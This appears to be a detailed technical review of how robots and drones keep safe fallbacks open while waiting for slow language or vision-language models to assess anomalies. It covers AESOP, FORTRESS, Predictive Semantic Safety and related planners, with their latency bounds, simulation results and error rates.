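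This proof holds even if the reasoner answers wrongly, because the reasoner can only choose a fallback that the planner has already checked or return the drone to normal flight, where a fallback remains available. The proof doesn't show that the drone is safe from whatever set off the alarm. If the detector flags a flock of birds and the drone's limits don't cover birds, the shared path may lead through the flock. If the perception system can locate the flagged object, engineers could add a no-fly zone around it until the reasoner answers.

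### Why only one fallback is certain

The theorem guarantees all the fallbacks that were available at the alarm, but only one in normal flight, because of the condition on shared commands. Suppose K requires two recovery plans to share three commands. The plan for the field begins a, b, c, d, and the plan for the parking lot begins a, b, c, p. After the drone carries out a, the remaining plans share only b and c, so together they no longer satisfy the condition. Another pair of plans might satisfy it, but there is no guarantee that one exists. This problem doesn't arise with a single plan, which has no other plan to share commands with.

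If only one fallback is available when the alarm is raised, the slow model can only decide whether to use it. For example, if a drone's only fallback is to land in a parking lot, the model may recognize that the lot is full of people but have nowhere else to send the drone.

The same difficulty affects the return to normal flight. Normal flight again requires the plans to share a full K steps of commands, but they have used up some or all of their shared commands during the wait. So it doesn't follow that the drone can keep the whole set of fallbacks it had at the alarm, although the published proof states that it can.

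Suppose a fixed-wing aircraft is flying toward a ridge, with a safe circle for loitering on each side. It can reach either circle if it starts to turn within 2 seconds. An alarm sounds. K is 1.5 seconds, so two recovery plans can share 1.5 seconds of straight flight before they separate. The model takes the full 1.5 seconds and decides that the anomaly is harmless. The aircraft must now turn left or right within half a second, so no two plans can share another 1.5 seconds and still reach different circles.

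The theorem still holds because it guarantees only one fallback. The rest of any one recovery plan, followed by commands that keep the robot at its destination, is a valid plan for normal flight. But the gap may matter in practice. A harmless object that set off the alarm will often still be in view one step later, so the detector may flag it again and start a new wait with fewer options. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the reasoner's decisions so that the same harmless anomaly doesn't trigger it twice.

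In simulations, they dealt with the shortage of options by solving the problem at each step for different combinations of at least two fallbacks and using the solution with the lowest objective value. This worked well with four landing sites, which have only 11 such combinations, but ten sites would have 1,013.

For a drone that can hover, the planner could also require the shared part of the plans to end in a hover from which every fallback is still within reach. One step later, the planner could extend the shared part by another step of hovering, which would keep every fallback available. AESOP doesn't include this condition, and the battery would limit how long the drone could hover.

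### Simulated and real flights

The main test of the planner was 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly that appeared after 1 to 4 seconds. The drone started from rest, could fly at up to 1.5 meters per second in each direction, and had four possible landing sites: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. Sinha and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the drone reached the site the language model had chosen.

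| Planner | Prepares fallbacks in advance | Allows for the model's delay | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Two flights in the same scenario show why preparing fallbacks was not enough. When the alarm sounded, the drone running Fallback-Safe MPC had plans to reach the two fields. It continued toward its goal while it waited for the model, and its planner replaced those plans with plans for the other two sites. By the time the model selected a field landing, the fields were out of reach, and the drone came down in an unsafe area. The drone running AESOP kept the fields within reach and landed in one.

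The theorem predicts the perfect score when the answer arrives in time. The score is still useful evidence because the planner used a simplified, linear model of the drone, while the simulator used the full equations of motion. The other two scores are less informative. Fallback-Safe MPC was designed for an alarm that sounds at the first fault, but in this test both of the other planners ignored the fast detector's warning until the slow model had answered. A planner that hovered at the first warning would have been a stronger comparison.

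Setting K to 1.5 seconds also made the test easier. That figure came from earlier work on conversational queries to GPT-4, and it is less than half the average time that Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoning step by step. The simulation had a 4-second horizon, so the drone would have had less than a second to reach its destination after an average answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 would have been too slow to use.

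The flights with a real quadrotor therefore used different settings, with a horizon of 10 seconds, a K of 4.3 seconds and a speed limit of 1 meter per second. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the slow reasoner. The drone had to land on a red box, but it could fall back to a blue box or hover in a holding zone.

With ordinary clutter on the ground, the drone landed normally. When another drone was sitting on the red box, the landing drone pulled back, waited for the model's answer and diverted to the blue box. When both boxes were occupied, it pulled back in the same way and then went to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the detector. The drone slowed down until the model judged the keyboard harmless, then landed on the red box.

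These flights convincingly show that the parts work together, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate. They also showed that the assumption of an exact model did not fully hold. The planner ignored the cushion of air that forms under a drone close to a surface, and the motion-capture system had a blind spot above the blue box, where the drone jumped upward slightly before landing.

In the simulations, a small onboard computer was powerful enough to run the planner about 42 times a second, even though the planner had to solve several versions of the problem at each step.

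### Choosing the latency bound

If K were set to the average response time, which was 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, many answers would arrive late. To choose K for the real flights, Sinha and colleagues sent the model 500 queries and recorded how long each took. The times clustered around two values, with a few outliers. The team set K at 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95 percent of those answers to have arrived in time.

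No answer was late in the flights. But the theorem requires every answer to arrive within K, and about 25 of the 500 test queries took longer than 4.3 seconds. If each answer independently has a 5 percent chance of being late, a drone has about an even chance of getting at least one late answer in 14 alarms.

Engineers could instead use the slowest of the 500 times. By the ranking argument from the previous section, the chance that the next answer takes even longer is then at most 1 in 501, as long as conditions stay the same. But a network that was fast in the laboratory may be slow over a city, and a strange scene may lead the model to write a longer answer. Requiring a strict output format helps by keeping answer length fairly stable.

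Failed requests can add much longer delays. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested cloud models as the decision-makers for a humanoid robot. When a service refused a request because of its rate limit, their software retried up to ten times, with growing pauses and a cap of 60 seconds. Such retries are reasonable in a conversation, but a planner would have to include them in K or forbid them. Bajrami and colleagues leave fixed numerical rules, such as stopping when a person is within half a meter, to conventional monitors that don't have to wait for a model.

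Running the model onboard avoids network delays, but its response time can still vary. Liu and Thapa Magar point out that a processor slows down when it overheats or reaches a power limit, which delays every answer. The slow model can also delay other programs. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulates a language model with 8 billion parameters sharing an accelerator chip with a quick program that makes decisions inside the control loop. Faster memory hardware alone still left 72 percent of deadlines missed, because the language model occupied the chip for long stretches.

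That result matters for AESOP because the fast detector and the planner have to run at every step, even while the slow model is working. If all three share a chip, starting the slow model after an alarm could slow down the programs that keep the fallbacks open. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared timing failure can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback meant to replace it. A separate processor for the slow model, or a scheduler that can interrupt it, would reduce this risk.

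A larger K makes late answers rarer but leaves the drone fewer steps (T − K) to reach its destination after the answer arrives. In the real flights, those steps lasted 5.7 seconds, enough to travel at most 5.7 meters. If K equaled T, the recovery plans would be identical, so they could reach different destinations only if those destinations overlapped.

K therefore has to be well below the horizon. To use GPT-4 with its 2024 average of 18.9 seconds and keep 5.7 seconds for travel, the planner would need a horizon of 24.6 seconds, or 492 steps instead of 200 at the control rate of the real flights. The longer horizon would also give errors in the drone's predicted motion more time to grow.

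A larger K also restricts flights on which nothing goes wrong, because the planner has to keep the fallbacks open in case an alarm comes. For the braking robot with 5 meters of free space ahead, raising the allowance from 3.1 to 4.3 seconds lowers the highest steady speed from 1.4 to 1.1 meters per second.

Newer hardware will shorten some waits. The vision-language-action model that Liu and Thapa Magar tested computes a sequence of commands in 0.22 seconds on a consumer graphics card. But developers can also use a faster chip for longer reasoning. Liu and Thapa Magar argue that longer reasoning is useful when a scene is difficult but changes slowly, and that a robot needs frequent updates when the scene changes fast.

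Using a faster model may sacrifice little scene awareness. Christensen and colleagues found that vision-language models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the awareness of harbor scenes that slower models had. By comparison, people could need more than 20 seconds to take over an automated inland vessel, even in simplified scenarios, according to early experiments they cite. A planner that waits for a human operator therefore needs a larger K than one that waits for a fast model.

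### When the answer is late

The published algorithm doesn't handle a late answer from the slow model. Once the wait exceeds K, the algorithm would require a negative number of shared commands from the planner. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether software could choose a fallback when time runs out.

If the model hasn't answered after K steps, the drone still has a valid plan for every fallback that was available at the alarm. The plans diverge after that point, so the drone may no longer be able to keep all of them open, but it can follow any one to its destination. A late answer therefore means the model can no longer choose freely among the fallbacks, but the drone can still stay within its physical limits, provided that the software commits to a plan in time.

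The software can also give up fallbacks one at a time. At each step, the planner looks for recovery plans that share at least their next command. If it finds them for every remaining fallback, the drone carries out that command and keeps waiting. Otherwise, the planner drops one fallback and tries again. A single remaining plan always works, so the drone always has at least one. If the model's answer names a fallback that is still on the list, the drone can take it.

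Engineers need to decide in advance which fallbacks to drop first. For the delivery drone, they might drop the parking lot before the field, because the field is less likely to contain people. Continuing the landing is a poor default, since the detector has flagged the scene and nothing has shown that it is safe.

Sinha and colleagues also suggest limiting the model's reasoning to a fixed number of words, or using its unfinished output. For instance, the model could name a provisional fallback before it begins to reason. At the deadline, the software would then have something better than a fixed ranking, but answers given without step-by-step reasoning tend to be less accurate.

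The model's answer can be out of date even if it arrives on time, because it is based on the scene at the moment of the alarm. In 4.3 seconds, a car could pull into the space where the drone is due to land. The theorem guarantees that the drone can reach that space, but checking whether it is still empty would require a newer observation.

### How AESOP fits into contingency planning

AESOP belongs to the field of *contingency planning*, which developed largely around autonomous cars. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the field's methods by whether the vehicle already knows which situation it is in. Reactive methods, including the classic Simplex switch, respond once the situation is clear, for instance by stopping the car after a sensor has failed. Proactive methods plan for several situations before the vehicle can tell which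 one it faces.

For example, suppose a car approaches an intersection where another car might yield or turn across its path. A proactive planner computes one plan for driving through and another for stopping. Both plans begin with the same commands, because the planner can't act on information it doesn't have yet. Mathematicians call this rule *non-anticipativity*, and AESOP's shared commands are a case of it.

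At the intersection, the planner waits for the other driver to do something that its sensors can measure. On the burning roof, the fire is already there when the alarm sounds, and the planner waits for the model to assess it. Engineers can time the model in tests, which is easier than predicting when a driver will decide. But the model may still be wrong about the fire after it answers, whereas the driver's choice is settled once the other car has turned.

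The review notes a similar divide across the field, where methods for physical hazards often come with formal guarantees and methods for semantic anomalies rely mostly on tests. The review lists AESOP among methods with probabilistic assurance, but that label doesn't fit either half of the design very well. The theorem about the planner is not probabilistic, and Sinha and colleagues prove no error rate for the two models that assess the scene.

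Contingency planners must also choose the *branching time*, when their plans separate. If the plans separate too early, the vehicle may commit to one before it has enough information. A later branching time makes it drive cautiously for longer to suit every possible outcome. AESOP fixes the branching time at K and finds plans that don't need to separate sooner.

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates how long a car can postpone its choice while keeping both options within reach. For the braking robot at a steady 2 meters per second with 5 meters free, this limit is 2 seconds. A robot that calculated the limit continuously could slow down whenever the limit fell below K. It could also use a careful model when it had 30 seconds to spare and a quick one when it had 5.

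Other planners make the number of options part of the goal. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) plans a path that keeps as many destinations as possible within reach for as long as possible. *HALO* (2023) applies an earlier version of this idea to landing. It aims to keep a minimum number of landing sites under consideration at all times, and searches for new ones as the vehicle gives up old ones.

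Keeping at least two sites available would give a slow reasoner a choice at every alarm, which AESOP's theorem doesn't guarantee. The drone would still have to find new sites in time, and over a dense city there may be none. Neither method assumes a fixed wait for a model, so engineers would have to require the options to remain available for K steps.

AESOP's theorem also assumes fixed limits on the robot's state, which suits a landing site better than a busy road. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner for cars that may meet traffic hidden behind buildings or parked vehicles. The car follows an optimistic plan only if, one step later, it would still have a safe fallback for every position that other road users could reach. Otherwise it follows the fallback from the previous step. The induction is almost the same as in Black-Box Simplex, but it applies to moving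 traffic. In practice, the planner assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

A simpler approach is to act first and reconsider later. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) built an agent for simulated, changing environments that acts quickly by reflex while a language model reflects in the background. This balanced speed and decision quality better than the alternatives they tested. The approach suits tasks in which the agent can correct a bad first move, but a drone that has flown out of reach of the field may not be able to correct its mistake. A language model also prepares and stores subgoals in advance, so the agent has to wait for fewer answers later.

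## Can the slow reasoning be done before the alarm?

Much of the slow reasoning can be done before the alarm. A foundation model can look for landing sites and list likely hazards while the drone is flying normally, and software can store the results. The drone then has less reasoning to wait for when an alarm sounds. However, the stored results may not fit what the drone has just met, because the model based them on an earlier scene or on hazards in general.

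The simplest version runs the model in the background while a fast controller reads the model's latest result. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a slow model typically updates its interpretation of the scene three to five times a second, and the module that computes the robot's movements uses only finished results. *TIC-VLA* (2026) also gives the controller the delay of each result and how far the robot has moved in the meantime. Both designs help a robot carry out its task, while others apply the same idea to fallbacks.

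### Preparing fallbacks during normal flight

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe FORTRESS, which moves most of the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm. With AESOP, engineers have to specify each landing site in advance. With FORTRESS, they only describe suitable sites in words, such as "empty flat roofs", and the software looks for them. It works as follows:

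1. During normal flight, a vision-language model called Molmo receives a camera image and a request to point to empty, horizontal roofs. Software combines the points with depth measurements and stores them as possible goals in three dimensions.
2. A language model receives a description of the surroundings and lists *failure modes*, which are short phrases such as "near human" or "high temperature".
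3. Software turns each phrase into a fast test for unsafe places.
4. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a planner loads the stored goals and searches for a path to one of them that avoids every unsafe place.

The fast tests use embeddings. Suppose an object detector reports a person and a ladder near some point. Software embeds that description and computes its distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the embedding of a failure mode. If the distance is below a threshold, Δ, the software classifies the point as unsafe. To set Δ, it uses descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely. If there are 200 such descriptions and at most 5 percent may be wrongly flagged as unsafe, it picks the largest Δ that leaves at least 190 of them classified as safe.

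Like any threshold set from safe data alone, this one limits false alarms but not missed hazards. The false-alarm allowance also applies to each failure mode separately, so ten failure modes at 1 percent each could together flag up to 10 percent of the safe descriptions, and fifty could flag up to half. This didn't happen in tests on made-up drone scenes, where the separation of safe scenes from unsafe ones generally improved, or at least got no worse, as language models supplied more failure modes, up to 50.

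The planner looks for the path whose worst point is as safe as possible. It grows a tree of short straight segments from the drone's position, discards those that enter an unsafe region, and passes the finished path to a conventional controller. Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone stays out of the unsafe regions if the planner keeps some extra distance from them. That distance has to cover the controller's tracking error and how much closer a straight segment can come to a hazard than either of its ends. For example, if the drone must stay 4 meters from a hazard and may stray 0.2 meters from its path, a planner that keeps the ends of each segment 4.3 meters away can use segments up to 1.84 meters long.

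The proof assumes the planner has already found a path, and doesn't show that one exists. AESOP's planner has a valid path to at least one fallback at every step, but FORTRESS starts looking for a path only when the alarm sounds, and by then there may be none.

### How good are the prepared tests?

Ganai and colleagues compared the fast tests with asking a slower model directly whether a scene was safe. They tested both on made-up descriptions of scenes around boats and cars, and on real detections from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes passed. Guessing would score 50 percent.

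| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |

In each setting, the best version of FORTRESS beat all the slower models. It took about 0.01 seconds per test on the drone's hardware, while o3-mini took 3.2 seconds to answer. But the best version used a different embedding model each time. Engineers who had picked Voyage AI's model because of its score on boats would have done worse on the ANYmal than if they had asked o3-mini. To choose well, they would need examples of unsafe scenes from the robot's own surroundings, and the method is supposed to work without those.

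The averages also hide a difference in the kind of error. On the ANYmal data, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18 percent of the unsafe scenes and flagged 2 percent of the safe ones. o4-mini missed none but flagged 30 percent of the safe ones. A drone with several roofs to choose from can afford to reject a good one, so for choosing a landing site the slower model's mistakes might do less harm. (All three of the slower models are now old, and current ones may do better.)

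The ANYmal test shows that a short list can cover a hazard that nobody put on it. The software passed a ladder and a person as safe when each appeared alone, but it matched a person standing on a ladder to the failure mode "worker injury". The safe data contained no such accident. The software would still pass a hazard that resembles none of the listed failure modes.

### FORTRESS in simulation and on a drone

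On a real quadrotor, finding goals took 5.8 seconds, listing failure modes took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model, and calibrating the tests took 4 to 5 seconds. All of this can be done before an alarm. The path search, which runs after the alarm, took 1.28 seconds on average, well below the 4.3 seconds that AESOP's planner allowed for in its real flights. But a drone moving at 2.5 meters per second would still travel 3.2 meters before it had a path.

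The main planning test used a drone above a city in the driving simulator CARLA. People, cars, fire trucks and traffic cones occupied some of the roofs. Ganai and colleagues adapted two earlier methods for comparison and gave both the same goal finder and path planner. The adapted AESOP kept 2 meters from physical objects regardless of what they were, and some of its paths led to a rooftop party or a fire truck. Safe-Lang normally relies on a person to say what the robot should avoid. The adapted version stayed 4 meters from every detected object and often found no path. FORTRESS planned a safe landing in over 90 percent of cases, and in the rest, something unsafe occupied every roof.

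This is good evidence that the fast tests help a planner tell a dangerous object from a harmless one. It provides little evidence about whether preparing is better than waiting, because each run began after the alarm.

In the hardware trial, the drone had to land on one of several model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, and one had parked vehicles. The drone chose a roof garden. Before using a stored goal, the software rechecked the site with current detections and rejected it if anything unsafe was too close. A roof that was empty when Molmo analyzed it but has since filled with people would fail this check if the object detector recognizes people and the list of failure modes includes them.

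### Predicting how objects will move

A hazard may also be about to appear. Suppose a ceiling light hangs from one loose bracket above a corridor. The floor below is clear, so a switch that checks only where obstacles are now would let a robot walk underneath. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to predict such hazards while the robot can still brake.

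The vision-language model receives a short video and the measured motion of the objects. For the ceiling light, it might output that the fixture is loose and will fall freely at some time in the next 8 seconds. An ordinary motion model then computes the fall for up to 17 possible release times. When a ball is rolling toward a stack of blocks, or dominoes are toppling, the vision-language model instead directly predicts the objects' positions over the next 2.5 seconds.

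These predictions will be somewhat wrong, so the software enlarges each predicted region by a conformal margin, calibrated on 1,000 simulated runs. The calibration used each run's largest position error over all objects and times, scaled because errors are normally larger further ahead. If the margin covers about 95 percent of these scaled errors, the enlarged regions will contain every listed object, at every time checked, in at least 95 percent of new runs under the same conditions.

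The robot's center must stay at least

r_R + r + s + m + 0.05 meters

from the predicted center of each object. Here r_R is the robot's radius of 0.403 meters, r is the object's radius, s is the spread between the different predictions, and m is the margin. For a block with a radius of 0.2 meters, a single prediction and a margin of 0.3 meters, the distance is about 0.95 meters.

The fallback is to brake. Every 0.02 seconds, a *safety filter* simulates braking from the robot's current state and checks each point on the path against where objects could be when the robot gets there. The filter then makes the smallest change to the complex controller's command that keeps the braking maneuver safe, so it can slow the robot gradually instead of switching controllers.

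In one simulated run, the robot began to brake at 2.88 seconds and had almost stopped by 4 seconds. The ceiling fixture came fully loose at 5.8 seconds, and the robot later walked around the debris. With the predictions turned off, the robot kept walking and collided with the falling fixture at 6.3 seconds.

### When a prediction is late or missing

Predictive Semantic Safety requests a new prediction about once a second and labels each one with the time of the observation it came from. Suppose the camera records the loose fixture at second 10, and the model predicts that it will fall between seconds 12 and 18. The prediction arrives at second 13. If the software counted from the arrival, it would expect the fall between seconds 15 and 21 and might let the robot pass underneath at second 14. Counting from the observation avoids this error, but the delay still uses up part of the forecast,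 so an 8-second forecast that arrives 3 seconds late has 5 seconds left. The 2.5-second forecasts for blocks and dominoes leave much less room for delay.

The software also checks that each new prediction covers the right objects and a suitable period, and that the robot could still brake safely given that prediction, without hitting any fixed obstacle. If the new prediction fails these checks, the software keeps using the old one until it expires or the filter can no longer satisfy it.

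If the model gives no valid prediction for an object, the calculation allows for the object being anywhere. When no valid prediction is left, the robot makes an emergency response, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

A new prediction fails the check if it shows the stack falling too soon for the robot to brake in time. The software then keeps the older, more optimistic prediction for as long as that remains valid. The proof needs this rule because it relies on a braking maneuver that works under the prediction in use. But such a rejection is evidence that the robot is in danger, and engineers would probably want it to trigger the emergency response immediately. Also, the 95 percent figure describes all the model's predictions, not just those that pass the check.

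### What 750 simulated episodes show

Kim, Fradi and colleagues tested five methods on a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method for 150 episodes, made up of 30 physical cases involving ceiling fixtures, stacks and dominoes, with five starting positions per case.

| Method | Information it uses | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier-function filter | Current obstacles | 20.0% |
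| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model | Camera image, goal and instruction | 37.3% |
| Backup filter | Current obstacles and a braking maneuver | 43.3% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety without the margin | Predicted motion and a braking maneuver | 98.7% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety | Predicted motion, the margin and a braking maneuver | 99.3% |

The backup filter used the same braking maneuver as the full method, so the gain of 56 percentage points comes mainly from predicting where objects will be. The conformal margin made a difference of only one episode in 150, which could easily be chance, so the experiment supports the calibration much less strongly than the predictions.

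An episode counted as safe if the robot hit nothing, even if it never reached its goal, so a robot that froze at the first unusual sight might also have scored well. In selected runs the robot did go on to reach its goal or walk around the debris, but the 99.3 percent figure doesn't measure that. The filters that used current obstacles also ignored an object until its lowest point was within 0.55 meters of the floor, so they couldn't react to a fixture hanging above that height. However, a filter that treated everything overhead as an obstacle would stop the robot from walking under any lamp.

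The most important limit is that engineers must list the objects and their sizes before the model makes any prediction. The rule about missing predictions protects the robot when the prediction for a listed object fails, but an unlisted object has no predicted region. The method also assumes that the robot's movements don't affect the objects, so it doesn't cover a robot that bumps into the stack. And because it represents danger as a moving object, a stationary danger such as a burning roof would need a different kind of prediction.

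### Keeping the old setting until the model answers

*Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has its responses prepared in advance but still assesses the scene after an alarm. A small vision-language model examines the last three camera frames up to three times a second. If it repeatedly reports unusual behavior, a larger model chooses a strategy, such as yielding, stopping or overtaking. Each strategy has its own prepared planner settings, including the minimum distance from obstacles and the target speed.

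Some of the slow reasoning takes place during training. A large cloud model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, took 11.6 seconds to choose a strategy. Huang and colleagues collected its choices, kept those that worked in simulation without a collision, and trained a smaller model on 2,000 of them. The smaller model takes 1.7 seconds. On 200 other scenes, it chose the verified strategy 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the cloud model.

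The planner keeps its previous settings for those 1.7 seconds, which Huang and colleagues present as a safety measure. This prevents half-finished answers from disturbing the controls, but it keeps the vehicle safe only if the old settings can handle whatever set off the alarm. They may well be adequate if the vehicle ahead brakes, because the planner still treats it as an obstacle. If the planner doesn't represent the danger, such as a fuel spill, the old settings would take the vehicle straight into it.

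The vehicle can also keep its old settings if it has enough room to respond later. In one test, it averaged 3 meters per second, so it would travel 5.1 meters while the model ran. If it could brake at 2 meters per second squared, it would need another 2.25 meters to stop. A hazard less than 7.35 meters away would be too close.

This planner has no verified switch underneath it, and its distance rule is soft, so it may come closer to an obstacle than the minimum distance if it accepts a penalty in its calculation. A safer policy for a design like this would be to apply a cautious setting as soon as the alarm sounds and relax it when the model responds. Whether that is safer still depends on the scene, since a sudden stop in traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

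In each of 20 simulated runs, a vehicle ahead that had been driving normally braked to a halt. The planner completed 95 percent of the runs, compared with 60 percent for an earlier method that called its model only when it met an unfamiliar object. This result is useful because familiar objects can behave dangerously. However, the success rates measure something different from those in the tests of Predictive Semantic Safety, which counted a robot that stopped for good as safe, whereas these runs counted as failures if the planner's vehicle got stuck.

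### How old can a stored result be?

Stored results, like a slow model's answers, need an age limit counted from when the camera image was taken. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, count from when the answer arrives. In their design, a vision-language model rates how strongly a wheeled robot should yield to what is in front of it, and a safety filter leaves more room when the rating is high. The robot discards a rating 1.8 seconds after receiving it. The model normally answers in 0.16 seconds, so counting from arrival makes little difference. But if a network fault made an answer take 5 seconds to arrive, the robot could use it until the image was 6.8 seconds old.

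When a rating from the model expires, Chen and Chandra's robot falls back on rules that use only distance and speed. In a simulated test, the robot left 1.55 meters around a person with the model's ratings and 0.96 meters with these rules alone, so an expired rating could bring it closer to a person. The ratings can only add caution to what the rules require, which is a sensible limit on the model's influence, but that extra caution disappears when the model stops answering. Predictive Semantic Safety has the opposite default, so it stops more often when its model is unreliable.

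A single age limit may not suit every scene, because old information does more harm when the view is unfamiliar. In the least familiar view that Liu and Thapa Magar tested, a 0.2-second delay raised the rate of safety violations by 16.5 percentage points more than the separate effects of the delay and the new view combined. They also found that, within a given viewpoint, the amount of disagreement between the robot's successive plans didn't predict which runs a delay would harm.

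Software can instead attach conditions to a stored result. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), a language model chooses a maneuver for a simulated car on a highway. The software stores the maneuver with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions such as "the gap ahead is at least 12 meters". It checks the conditions at every step and discards the maneuver if one fails.

In the tests with GPT-5.4 mini, the model calls took about 4 seconds in total, so a stored maneuver had to last that long for the car to avoid waiting. Longer maneuvers reduced the car's average speed, from 73 kilometers per hour when each lasted 1 second to 50 when each lasted 12. There were no collisions at any setting, so the tests can't show whether the checks prevent crashes.

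Conditions of this kind work well for traffic because the car can measure the quantities that make a maneuver unsafe. They are less suited to semantic judgments. If a model has judged a roof to be clear and the roof later catches fire, no condition on distance or speed will detect the fire. Either the slow model or a fast test such as FORTRESS's has to check the roof again.

### What went wrong on a physical robot

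Stored results also have to be in the right place. *System-1/2 Safe Autonomy* (2026), an undergraduate thesis from Princeton, describes an attempt to combine a vision-language model with a planner on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The model was meant only to add hazards to the robot's map, and the planner, which had recursive feasibility, would keep the robot away from them. The planner worked in simulation with ordinary geometric limits, but the full system on the physical robot remained "far from robust deployment".

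The model was slow, and the system misplaced hazards on the map and recorded some more than once. The software that outlines objects in images sometimes failed. The robot had an unstable estimate of its own movement, limited computing power, and fragile basic walking software.

This is one student's project, and a larger team might have fixed many of these faults. The list is still informative because reasoning in advance solves only the problem of slowness. It may also make position errors worse. FORTRESS stores its landing sites as coordinates, so if the drone's position estimate drifts by a meter after Molmo has found a roof, the stored site will be off by a meter too. Neither experiment tested this problem, because the FORTRESS drone was tracked by an external motion-capture system and Predictive Semantic Safety ran only in simulation. A delivery drone over a real city would need to locate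 its stored sites again before using them.

### Preparing compared with waiting

Reasoning before the alarm allows a faster response than waiting for the slow model to judge the actual scene, but only to hazards that match something stored in advance.

| Design | Hazards that nobody anticipated | Results that have gone stale |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | The slow model can assess anything that the fast detector flags | The planner keeps its paths up to date, but the answer describes the scene at the alarm |
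| FORTRESS | Covered if they resemble a listed failure mode | Software tests a stored site again before using it |
| Predictive Semantic Safety | Not covered unless the object is on the list | Predictions keep their observation time and expire |
| Event-adaptive planner | Covered if the small model notices them and a prepared strategy suits them | The old settings stay in force until the model answers |

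Reasoning after the alarm works better for unfamiliar hazards. Suppose a film crew has set up a smoke machine on the roof. A model that sees the scene after the alarm may work out that the smoke is harmless but the crew is in the way. A list written ten minutes earlier is unlikely to mention film crews, although "near human" might cover them. When there is no time to wait, a reasonable response from a stored list is more useful than a careful answer that arrives after the drone has landed.

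Engineers could combine the two. The model would find landing sites during normal flight, and a planner like AESOP's would keep several of them within reach. After an alarm, the fast tests would rule out the sites that looked unsafe while the slow model assessed the rest. If the model didn't finish in time, the drone would go to the best site that had passed the tests.

The difficulty is computing time. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the planner has a valid path to at least one site at every control step, which was every 0.05 seconds in the real flights. FORTRESS's path search takes 1.28 seconds on average, or about 26 of those steps. A combined design would need a faster planner, or would have to store a path it had already checked, as Black-Box Simplex does, and replace it only when a new search finished.

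## How often are semantic triggers wrong, and what do their errors cost?

The better semantic triggers in published tests miss roughly 5 to 20 percent of dangers and raise false alarms on roughly 5 to 30 percent of harmless scenes. False alarms can become far more common in unfamiliar surroundings. When a trigger misses a danger, the robot has only its physical protection. False alarms delay the robot, and because a trigger may check the scene ten times a second, even a low false-alarm rate can stop the robot from finishing its task.

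### AESOP's error rates in 2024

AESOP's fast detector compares the embedding of each new scene with stored embeddings of ordinary ones. In the simplest version, which uses only the closest match, the anomaly score is

s = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where e is the embedding of the new scene and the eᵢ are the stored embeddings. A scene that exactly matches a stored one scores −1, and a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.6 scores −0.6. (The main tests used the five closest matches instead of one.)

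Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and taking the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5 percent of ordinary scenes will therefore set off the alarm, provided that new scenes resemble the stored ones.

The best version of the detector correctly labeled 94 percent of written descriptions of scenes from an air taxi's flights as ordinary or unusual, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. An embedding model with 110 million parameters reached 93 percent. But the stored scenes included nearly every ordinary thing the air taxi could meet in the test, and accuracy fell when they included fewer of these things.

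The slow reasoner had to decide which of the unusual scenes were dangerous, such as one with a fighter jet nearby.

| Model | Written reasoning | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | No | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 89% | 10% |

Written reasoning made GPT-4 much better at catching dangers. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at catching them but halved its false alarms. The real drone flights used GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning because it was fast enough, although it was clearly less accurate than GPT-4.

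In AESOP, the drone switches to a fallback only if the detector flags the scene and the reasoner then confirms the danger. If the detector caught 95 percent of dangers and the reasoner confirmed 89 percent of those, the pair would catch about 85 percent of all dangers.

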